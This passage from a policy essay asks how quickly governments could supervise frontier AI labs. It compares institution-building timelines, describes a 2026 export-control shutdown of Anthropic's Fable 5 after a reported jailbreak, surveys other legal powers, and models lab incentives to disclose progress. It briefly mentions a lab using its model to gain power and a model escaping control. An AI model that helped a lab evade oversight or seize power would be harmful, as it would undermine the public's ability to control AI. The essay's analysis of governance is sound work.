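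The GAO had warned that large organizations, public or private, can take five to seven years to transform themselves successfully (Government Executive, 2005). EHS Today's *GAO Report Finds DHS Performance Lacking* describes that range as a minimum, even for reorganizations easier than the department's. The department took much longer in some areas. Currie's *Key Areas for DHS Action and Congressional Oversight* (2025) reports that its information technology and financial management were still on the high-risk list after 22 years, and that 459 of the GAO's recommendations remained open.

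A new institution can do a narrow job well while the rest of it is still in disorder, so these findings can make the department sound more helpless than it was. Auditors find faults in every large agency, and bad accounts do not stop border guards from checking passports. The Transportation Security Administration, one of the agencies the department absorbed, had hired tens of thousands of airport screeners within a year of its founding law.

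This is only partly reassuring for an AI supervisor, because learning to judge whether a lab's next training run is safe takes longer than the few weeks needed to train an airport screener. The Homeland Security merger is most relevant to a state-run AGI project, which would have to combine several rival companies with their own software, security rules and loyalties. Such a project might employ far fewer people than the department, which would help, but it would have to merge them while doing very difficult research. A year of confusion could use up most of the warning period.

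### The AI institutes and the 2026 task force

Governments have already built several small AI bodies, faster than they built most of the institutions in the table. Britain announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and gave it £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and published its first results from testing models in May 2024. By 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year.

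The U.S. AI Safety Institute started in November 2023 inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. It had a director by February 2024 and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by August. In November 2024 it published its first test of a model, which it ran with its British counterpart. Congress gave it about $10 million for its first full year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

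Both governments therefore took about a year to get from an announcement to a published test. They could move this fast because the institutes needed no new law and relied on companies to cooperate. The institutes were also small. NASA's first budget, in today's money, was about 100 times the American institute's. Testing a finished model is much easier than supervising the research that produces the next one. Still, the institutes give their governments people who know the field, and a larger institution could grow out of them.

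The Super Intelligence Force began even faster. Trump announced it five days after the September accord (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026), and it adopted its charter 11 days later, at its first official meeting. The companies' first deadlines, at the end of December, fall 93 days after the accord.

But the task force has no budget, and its leaders all have other jobs. One of them, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is supposed to build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force can set short deadlines partly because the companies, not the government, have to do the work.

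The White House office that Bush created after the 2001 attacks is a close parallel. He announced it within ten days and signed the order creating it in October, but the office had no control over other agencies' budgets. The Department of Homeland Security opened 15 months after that order. If the task force of October 2026 led to a real AI department on the same schedule, the department would open in January 2028.

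### What an institution would need to supervise a lab

An institution that could supervise a frontier lab would need experts with security clearances, a way to pay them, secure computers and the authority to give orders. The government could work on all of these at once, so building the institution would take as long as the slowest of them.

Supervising a single lab might take about 100 technical experts, roughly as many as the British institute has. Federal agencies usually take more than three months to hire someone, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months in 2024 and 2025. If clearance starts only after hiring, the two take nearly a year. An agency can save months by granting temporary clearances or borrowing people from the NSA and the national laboratories. It will still struggle to find enough candidates, because clearances are normally limited to citizens, and Harris and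 Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals.

Pay is a further obstacle. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that. The government has avoided this problem before by hiring through contractors. During World War II, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, so the government did not have to put the laboratory's scientists on its own payroll. A similar contract might take a few months to arrange, though researchers would still earn less than at a lab about to reach AGI.

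Secure computing takes the longest to build. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and people who build data centers, and concluded that a national superintelligence project would need a new data center designed for security from the start. Essential infrastructure takes years to obtain, and some security measures still need months or years of research. Key components come from China, and replacing them with American ones would also take years. These supply problems are real, though Harris and Harris want the government to start early and so have a reason to stress long delays.

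A company can build data centers much faster if it does less to protect them from spies. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got a very large AI data center running in 122 days by putting it in an empty factory. A government in a hurry could do the same, or take over a lab's existing data centers and accept the risk of theft for a while. An agency that only supervised a lab would not need a new data center, because its staff could work inside the lab's own. The long delays for secure computing therefore affect a state-run project much more than supervision.

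The experts would also need clear powers. For a state-run project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. It would have its own auditors and a risk team separate from the people managing the risks. In the six cases in the table that involved a new law, Congress passed the law 3 to 18 months after the decision. A supervisor might not have to wait for Congress if it could borrow powers that existing departments hold.

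Some parts could be ready sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, modeled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, the 1959 system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A supervisor with about 100 experts could plausibly open six to twelve months after a decision. Opening in six months would depend on temporary clearances, borrowed staff and either a quick law or no new law. A state-run project with properly secured computers would take several years. One that used the labs' buildings and staff could open much sooner, but it would start with the labs' security problems.

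### The three warning times

Of the seven institutions with a clear trigger, only ARPA would have opened within the short warning period described earlier, which runs from November 2026 to about August 2027. Suppose the government acted quickly and decided to create a supervisor on January 31, 2027, the day the Pentagon committee's report is due. At the median pace of eight months from decision to opening, the supervisor would open at the end of September, more than a month too late. At ARPA's pace, it would open around the end of April, and its staff would have about three months to learn their jobs. A program on the Warp Speed model could start even sooner, though its staff would have just as much to learn.

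A medium warning of about three years makes the outcome much less certain. An institution that took the median 17 months from trigger to opening would open in April 2028, with about 20 months left before the end of 2029. That is probably long enough for a supervisor to become useful, because Britain's institute published test results six months after it opened. But it is less than the 31 months NASA needed to send someone into space or the 35 months the Manhattan District needed to test a bomb. A state-run project that started from nothing would probably still be catching up when the warning period ended.

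With ten years of warning, the government could do almost everything slowly. Even an institution that took 17 months to open and then the GAO's full seven years to work well would be ready with more than a year left.

The second premise is therefore correct about new institutions, but how much this matters depends on the warning time and what the government tries to build. Slow construction nearly rules out a new supervisor if the warning is short, but with a medium warning it is mainly a problem for the larger kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted.

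### How far to trust eight cases

Eight cases is a small sample, and the results depend on which event counts as the trigger. Counting from the British report instead of Einstein's letter shortens the Manhattan Project's total from 34 months to 13. For the Director of National Intelligence, counting from the commission's report instead of the attacks shortens it from 43 months to nine. With both changes, the overall median drops from 17 months to 13, and the number of institutions that open within nine months rises from one of seven to two, but most would still miss the short deadline.

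A more serious problem is that the table includes only institutions that were built. A commission recommended a homeland security agency early in 2001, but Congress had not created one by the September 11 attacks. In 2017, the House voted for a separate space corps, but Congress dropped the idea from the final law. Congress also did not create the AGI program that the US-China commission recommended. Including failed and delayed proposals like these would make governments look slower, so this bias does not weaken the timing objection.

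The table also leaves out most temporary programs, which governments often turn to first in an emergency. Warp Speed would have been one of its fastest entries. The government of 2027 will also have AI tools that no earlier government had. These could draft laws, plan the organization and process much of the paperwork for clearances, but they can't make senators agree or make the NSA trust someone it doesn't know. Both the omission and the new tools suggest that the median overstates the time needed by a government that knows it is in a hurry and doesn't insist on a permanent agency.

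None of the eight institutions had to take control of an unwilling company's most important work. The Manhattan Project's contractors were helping to fight a war, and the Atomic Energy Commission inherited laboratories and factories that the government already controlled. NACA's staff were federal employees before they joined NASA. An agency supervising AI might have to learn from engineers whose employer wanted the agency to fail, while the technology changed faster every month. It would then probably take longer to become competent than the earlier institutions did, even if it opened just as quickly. If there is little warning, the government's best chance of acting in time is to use the departments and powers it already has.

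## Controlling a lab quickly with powers the government already has

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline, about a day after senior officials heard of a flaw in one of them. The government needed no new law or agency to do this. If officials can control a lab without either, the slowness of legislatures and new institutions matters much less.

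### The argument that existing powers are enough

Forecasters who expect soft nationalization think the US government will want control over some uses of AI, especially hacking, weapons development and anything that might help China. They note that private American labs lead the field, that AI is becoming important to military power, and that Washington has prioritized technological superiority for decades. Officials can demand reports, restrict a lab's customers, limit its use of computing power, vet its staff or impose security rules, and they can add measures as their worries grow.

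On this view, full nationalization would be much harder and would give officials little they could not get in other ways. Companies such as Google are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI research into the rest of their business, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Critics answer that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome these obstacles.

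Supporters of the forecast expect government control to grow over two to five years, partly because officials need time to become as concerned as AI researchers are. That might be soon enough with three years' warning, but with nine months' warning, a lab would reach AGI before the process was properly under way.

Seth Herd thinks a few armed agents could take charge of a lab, but he expects officials to start with a polite request. Two of them might visit each company, explain that their superiors want to follow its progress, and say they hope nothing official will be necessary. Laws on exporting military technology would back up the request, and Herd, who isn't a lawyer, considers them so broad that a company would be foolish to fight them in court. He is describing what officials could do once they cared about AGI, and he concedes that nobody knows whether they will start to care in time.

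If he is right, the hypothetical government described earlier would respond much faster. If it decided and acted in a few days instead of four months, its whole response would take little more than five months, so it would finish in time even with six months of warning.

### How the government shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend against hackers.

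Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday. White House officials asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that it believed users could remove the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

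*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the matter had reached the president's chief of staff by Friday morning. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Officials say they spent hours urging the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not unlock the model's most dangerous abilities, but he did not persuade the officials.

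The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for all users.

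Several accounts say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the figure to a source at Anthropic, who said that in a 1 p.m. phone call the government gave the company that long to take both models down. Anthropic missed the deadline. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the call and less than five hours after the written order.

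The government could act this quickly partly because it was already worried. Officials had been dealing with Mythos since April. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. So officials acted on a specific report in one day, but only after taking about two months to become alarmed about AI hacking. Anyone who expects them to move as fast on AGI has to assume that they will already be worried about it.

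### What Anthropic gave up to get its models back

Reversing the order took much longer than issuing it. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after nearly 19 days offline.

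In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests.

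Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company will let officials test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release, and will assign staff to help. It will also set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide significant computing power for government research. Some of this continues work the company was already doing. But an order about two products led to promises about future ones in less than three weeks, far faster than the two to five years that supporters of the soft nationalization forecast expect.

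OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in late June without receiving an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly that the process was not quite "optimal". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this as showing that officials were not singling out Anthropic. The episode also resembles Herd's quiet visit, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

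The pressure worked even though officials had not explained what would satisfy them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to win approval. Such uncertainty can make companies more obedient for a while, because a cautious company will do more than it has to. But it is much less useful for steering a lab's research, because a lab can't do what officials want until they have decided what that is.

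### Who judged the danger

The government acted fast, but it may have acted on a mistaken belief. When Anthropic tested the jailbreak, it found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had only asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar case, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). But David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration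 felt it had proof after running Amazon's findings past the NSA.

Members of Congress could not find out who had done the technical work. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick which officials or outside evaluators had taken part and whether rival models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The department has its own AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who, by Anthropic's account, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

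Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and the NSA's reasons are secret. On the public evidence, though, the company has the stronger technical argument. The wrongly blocked release left Anthropic's customers without access for less than three weeks. Officials who made a similar mistake about AGI might halt a harmless project or decide that a dangerous one was safe.

The government also depended on outsiders for its evidence. Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic had released it, and at least five other companies called senior officials with concerns, according to Axios. If a lab used a model only for its own research, no customer could find a flaw in it and report it to officials. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators because labs train and run their models in the companies' data centers. The cloud companies might notice a sudden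 change in a lab's use of computing power, but they would not necessarily learn what the lab's model could do.

### The Pentagon's failed demand

An earlier dispute with the same company shows that it is much harder to make a lab do something than to make it stop. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted that the military not use them to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

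In late February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a few days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its models on those terms, or to declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the military could not do without Anthropic and the second that it could not safely use it.

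Anthropic refused, and the government carried out only the second threat. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then applied the supply chain label to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan note that the government had never before given this label to an American business. The label barred the armed forces from using the models and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

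Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the designation, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The litigation was still under way in late July, according to the Atlantic Council.

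The fight also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of it, according to a headline accompanying Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Hegseth was still celebrating throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon that month, so the government had punished the company without getting the contract it wanted.

The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because the Pentagon could buy models from Anthropic's rivals and so had less reason to use every power it had. A government that feared for its own survival would push harder. Still, Anthropic could obey the June order by switching something off, and officials could tell within minutes whether it had. Obeying the Pentagon would have required it to supply, maintain and perhaps retrain a model for purposes it opposed. A lab can do such work slowly or badly, and officials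 who don't understand the technology may not notice.

### Export controls

Export controls are the fastest of the powers that officials have tried. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for a particular item and takes effect at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that officials do not have to consult the public first, and that the department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critic of the June order calls export controls the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

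It is legally unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. When a user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department also explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

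Another weakness of the letter is that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a technology, giving someone access to the model begins to look like transferring the technology. This argument is unlikely to succeed, according to Harvard Law Review, because the export rules treat giving foreigners in the United States a finished program differently from giving them its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from the program to the code.

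Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic could hardly risk challenging the order but might well win if it did. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even an unlawful order can achieve what officials want if they need it for only a few weeks.

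### The other powers

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them before other orders. Officials can also use it to direct scarce materials, services and facilities, and to collect information, as the Biden administration did when it required labs to report on training. Officials can issue an order within days. A lab could argue in court that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product, and that the government can't order it to prioritize a product it doesn't make.

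The Defense Production Act no longer allows the seizure that Spencer Ackerman wants, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A 1948 military conscription law lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but no court has considered whether it would cover an AI lab. Courts can move fast when the stakes are obvious. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 without a clear basis in statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months.

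Procurement gives the government influence over companies that want its business. The government can stop buying in a day, and it can ask for almost anything in a contract, including officials on site. But a lab can turn the contract down, and the leverage is shrinking because government work is a small part of revenue for labs that sell to companies all over the world. A designation like the one the Pentagon used goes further, since it also affects what contractors may buy, but a company can challenge it in court, as Anthropic has.

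The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. A president could sign an order in a day that cuts a lab off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers. But the act exempts informational materials, and according to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answers might qualify. And the main existing emergency order on communications technology covers imports, not exports.

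Legal challenges to orders under this act can take a long time. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, more than ten months after Trump used it to impose his broadest ones. If the government had only a short warning of AGI, an order against a lab could stay in force for the entire critical period before a court decided whether it was legal.

Classification would let officials decide who may see a piece of research. Ordinarily, they can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has paid for, which leaves out most research at private labs. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons secrets even when a private citizen discovers them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the Act as a model for AI but concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law first.

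That law would be hard to defend in court. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects AI research, so an order not to publish it would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional unless officials can show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Officials might manage this for a method of building superintelligence, but they would have to convince a judge that the danger was real, so the court would have to recognize AGI's stakes too. Mark and Scher also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

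### Whether these powers reach inside a lab

The shutdown of Fable removed a product from the market, but it did not stop Anthropic from training its next model or direct the company's research. To prevent a lab from gaining decisive capability, a government would need to control internal deployment, which existing powers only partly allow. The speeds in the table are estimates, counted from a decision to act.

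| Power | Fastest likely use | Effect on a lab's internal work | Control over research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Hours | Can bar foreign staff from using a model | None |
| Defense Production Act | Days | Can require reports, and might put government work first in line for computing power | Only over work the government orders |
| Procurement | Hours to stop buying, months to agree a contract | Whatever the lab accepts | Only over work the government pays for |
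| Emergency economic powers | Days | Can cut off foreign investors and suppliers | None |
| Classification | Days for government work, a new law for most private research | Can limit access to cleared staff | Over who sees it, not over its direction |

The June order did restrict work inside the company in one respect. Until Lutnick's letter of June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This part of the order may have the firmest legal basis. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the clearest case of a controlled technology, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving an employee access to them is probably a release. Many researchers at American labs are foreigners, so a strict order could seriously disrupt a lab's work within a day.

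But the order would disrupt a lab without giving the government control of it. American citizens and permanent residents could continue the work, but without colleagues who might have noticed a danger or known how to fix it. The order would also matter less as AI did more of the research, because AI agents have no nationality. A lab that had automated most of its work could lose a third of its staff and still make rapid progress.

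The Defense Production Act might slow research more. If officials used it to order a lab, or the cloud company that serves it, to run a large government project first, the lab would have fewer chips for its own experiments. Computing power may be the main limit on the speed of automated research, so this could give the government more warning. Nobody has tried it, and the government would need a real defense project that could use the chips.

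Officials could get more by blocking a lab's products and offering to restore them only if the company let government staff supervise its internal work. Anthropic made broad promises within three weeks of the June order, when it was preparing to sell shares and could not afford a long ban. A similar bargain might give officials the final say over new training runs within a month or two, without a new law.

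That works only if the lab still needs its customers. A lab that kept its best model in-house would still face pressure, because officials could also block the older models whose sales pay for its computing power. The pressure would weaken if the lab had enough money and chips to reach AGI without further sales. Whether such a lab could defy an order is a separate problem. Officials would also need to know what to ask for and have experts to send. In June they could ask Anthropic to fix a particular jailbreak, but they have no comparable list of demands for a lab whose AI is improving itself. Assembling the 100 or so experts needed to supervise such a lab would take months, even if getting the legal power to place them there took only weeks.

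Using these powers on weak evidence could also leave the government with less warning next time. The Atlantic Council points out that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can lead to a ban. It proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a public model, and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These rules would barely slow an urgent order. But the required finding concerns harm from a public product, and a lab that automated its research in private might not have harmed anyone yet.

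### China's standing means of control

Chinese officials need to improvise less, because they influence companies all the time. Besides security reviews and registration rules, The Cairo Review lists data rules, state purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance. A regulator who wants a lab to change course can use several of these measures at once, and the lab has little hope of blocking them in court.

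Chinese regulators have also moved as fast as Lutnick did. In November 2020, they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi four days after it listed in New York. Neither company publicly fought the decision in court.

China's written rules on AI have the same gap as America's. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI apply to services for the public in China and exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a lab that kept its best model for research could fall outside them. But the party-state also has a presence inside companies. Many large companies have internal party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. An official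 on the board can ask about internal research before a crisis, which no American power provides for.

Beijing still has reasons to hold back. Taking control of labs could drive away their best engineers, and The Cairo Review notes that a 2025 law reaffirms the place of private companies in the economy. China could probably put officials in charge of a lab within days of deciding to, but those officials would have the same trouble as American officials in judging what its researchers were doing.

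## Whether a lab close to decisive capability would bring in the government

American officials have no seat on a lab's board, so they mostly learn about its internal research from the lab. The fourth premise of the timing objection is that a lab close to decisive capability would not hand over control unasked. But the lab could keep running the project and tell officials how far it had got, which would save them a lot of time. If this cut recognition to one month, the hypothetical government described earlier could respond in five months instead of nine. To give it that time, the lab would have to come forward at least five months before it had decisive capability, when its leaders might still doubt that they would get there.

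### What the lab could do

The leaders of such a lab would have at least six options, and they could combine several of them.

| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the government and ask for help | Protection from spies, legal safety, public legitimacy, help with dangers the lab can't manage alone | Officials may take control, wipe out the shareholders' gains or use the AI in ways the lab opposes |
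| Tell the government and bargain over terms | Contracts, protection and some say over how officials use the model | Officials may punish the lab for bargaining, and a rival may accept worse terms |
| Tell officials only what the law requires | Low legal risk, and most secrets stay in the company | No help with security, and officials may later feel misled |
| Keep the model internal and say little | Faster research, no warning to rivals, no new demands from officials | Lost sales, a risk of leaks, and harsher treatment if officials find out |
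| Release the model widely | Revenue, and customers who would object to a takeover | Misuse, lawsuits, and rivals who learn from the model's answers |
| Use the model to gain power | Freedom from officials and rivals | It is criminal and dangerous, and staff might revolt |

The threat of espionage is probably a lab's best reason to ask the government for help. A company can hire guards and encrypt its models, but it can't keep out a foreign intelligence service on its own, and the NSA may know who is trying to break in. However, the lab could then lose many of its foreign researchers, because officials who guard a secret usually want to decide who may know it.

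Labs also have reasons to distrust the administration. In June, President Trump told Axios (2026) that he no longer saw Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a national security threat, "but a week ago, maybe". By then the administration had treated the company in a way that governments usually reserve for foreign adversaries. Its leaders might reasonably wonder what the same officials would do if they learned the company was close to AGI.

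Rivals make it riskier for a lab to bargain with the government. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic when it held out for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours. A lab with a large lead would be harder to undercut because no rival could offer officials the same capability. It could also warn officials that a government takeover of the lab might let China catch up. Bargaining therefore becomes more attractive as the lab gets closer to decisive capability.

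Shareholders complicate the choice further. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Investors would welcome news of a breakthrough, but not news that officials might take it over. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, so many more people would now lose money in a takeover.

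### A worked example

Fear of expropriation, in which the state takes a company's property or most of its value, can make a lab keep quiet even when it would like the government's help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finishing the project under their own control is worth 100 to a lab's leaders. If they keep quiet, there is a 40% chance that officials find out anyway, take over and punish them, an outcome worth 10 to them. The expected value of keeping quiet is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64.

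If the leaders tell officials early and stay in charge, they get 110, because protection from spies and some government contracts are worth an extra 10. If officials take over, the leaders get 20. With a 60% chance of a takeover, disclosure is worth 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 20, or 56, so they keep quiet. They would disclose only if they put the chance of a takeover below about 51%.

| Situation | Value of disclosing | Value of keeping quiet |
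|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a takeover after disclosure | 56 | 64 |
| A credible promise cuts that chance to 20% | 92 | 64 |
| The chance stays at 60%, but compensation raises the leaders' payoff from 20 to 60 | 80 | 64 |
| No promise, but the chance of being found out rises from 40% to 60% | 56 | 46 |

Either kind of promise changes the lab's decision from silence to disclosure, if it covers only labs that come forward. If officials offered the same terms to a lab they had caught hiding its work, silence would become more attractive too. Officials can also get labs to disclose without promising anything, by becoming better at detecting hidden work.

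The payoffs depend on what the leaders care about. If they feared that the model might escape their control, finishing alone might be worth only 70 to them. Silence would then be worth 46, and they would disclose despite the 60% chance of a takeover. The example also treats disclosure as a single decision, whereas real leaders could wait a month for a better test result, and then another month. Each delay would look harmless to them, but together the delays could take up most of the government's warning time.

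### Bostrom's terms

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes terms that might reassure a lab. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would set safety rules, and it could block products or halt the development of more advanced models until they met its standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

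Bostrom gives good reasons for an AGI company to fear expropriation, though his main aims are to spread the ownership of AGI and reduce the danger of a race between states, not to make labs more open with officials. The company might make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs. Defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company would have fewer jobs to offer, so Bostrom wants political and business elites to own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

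A promise not to seize a company is least reliable when the company is most powerful. A government that made one in 2026 might change its mind once a lab's AI could threaten it. Bostrom suggests backing the promise with formal laws and treaties, and with measures that would make a seizure physically difficult. A company could keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and American data centers would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending messages signed with them.

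These measures might make a lab more willing to disclose its progress, but they would also help it resist officials who had good reason to step in. Data centers abroad would be hard for American officials to reach in an emergency and would give spies more places to break into. Compensation agreed in advance seems safer, since it protects the owners' money without limiting what officials can do. But it would be less persuasive to lab leaders who care more about running the project than about its profits.

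Bostrom also expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He suggests that the company might meet regularly with a dedicated task force of technical experts and senior officials, or have government representatives working inside it. This may be the most useful part of his proposal for the timing problem, because officials who followed the work from month to month would not have to wait for the lab's leaders to decide when to tell them.

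### What the labs have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A government project could qualify in principle, but the charter contains no promise to tell a government if OpenAI is in the lead.

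The company's newer principles leave out the pledge, as Euronews (2026) pointed out in April. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), expects periods when the company will "need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He also wants democratic processes, not the labs alone, to settle key decisions about AI. This comes closer to a promise to bring in the government, but OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun and what collaboration meant. Elsewhere, OpenAI opposes concentrating power "among a few companies, governments, or individuals", which would be a reason not to give one government the final say.

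Some labs have promised in their safety frameworks to notify officials. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious public risk that the company had not reduced. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. According to The Cairo Review, crossing a threshold triggers stronger controls, but OpenAI applies them itself.

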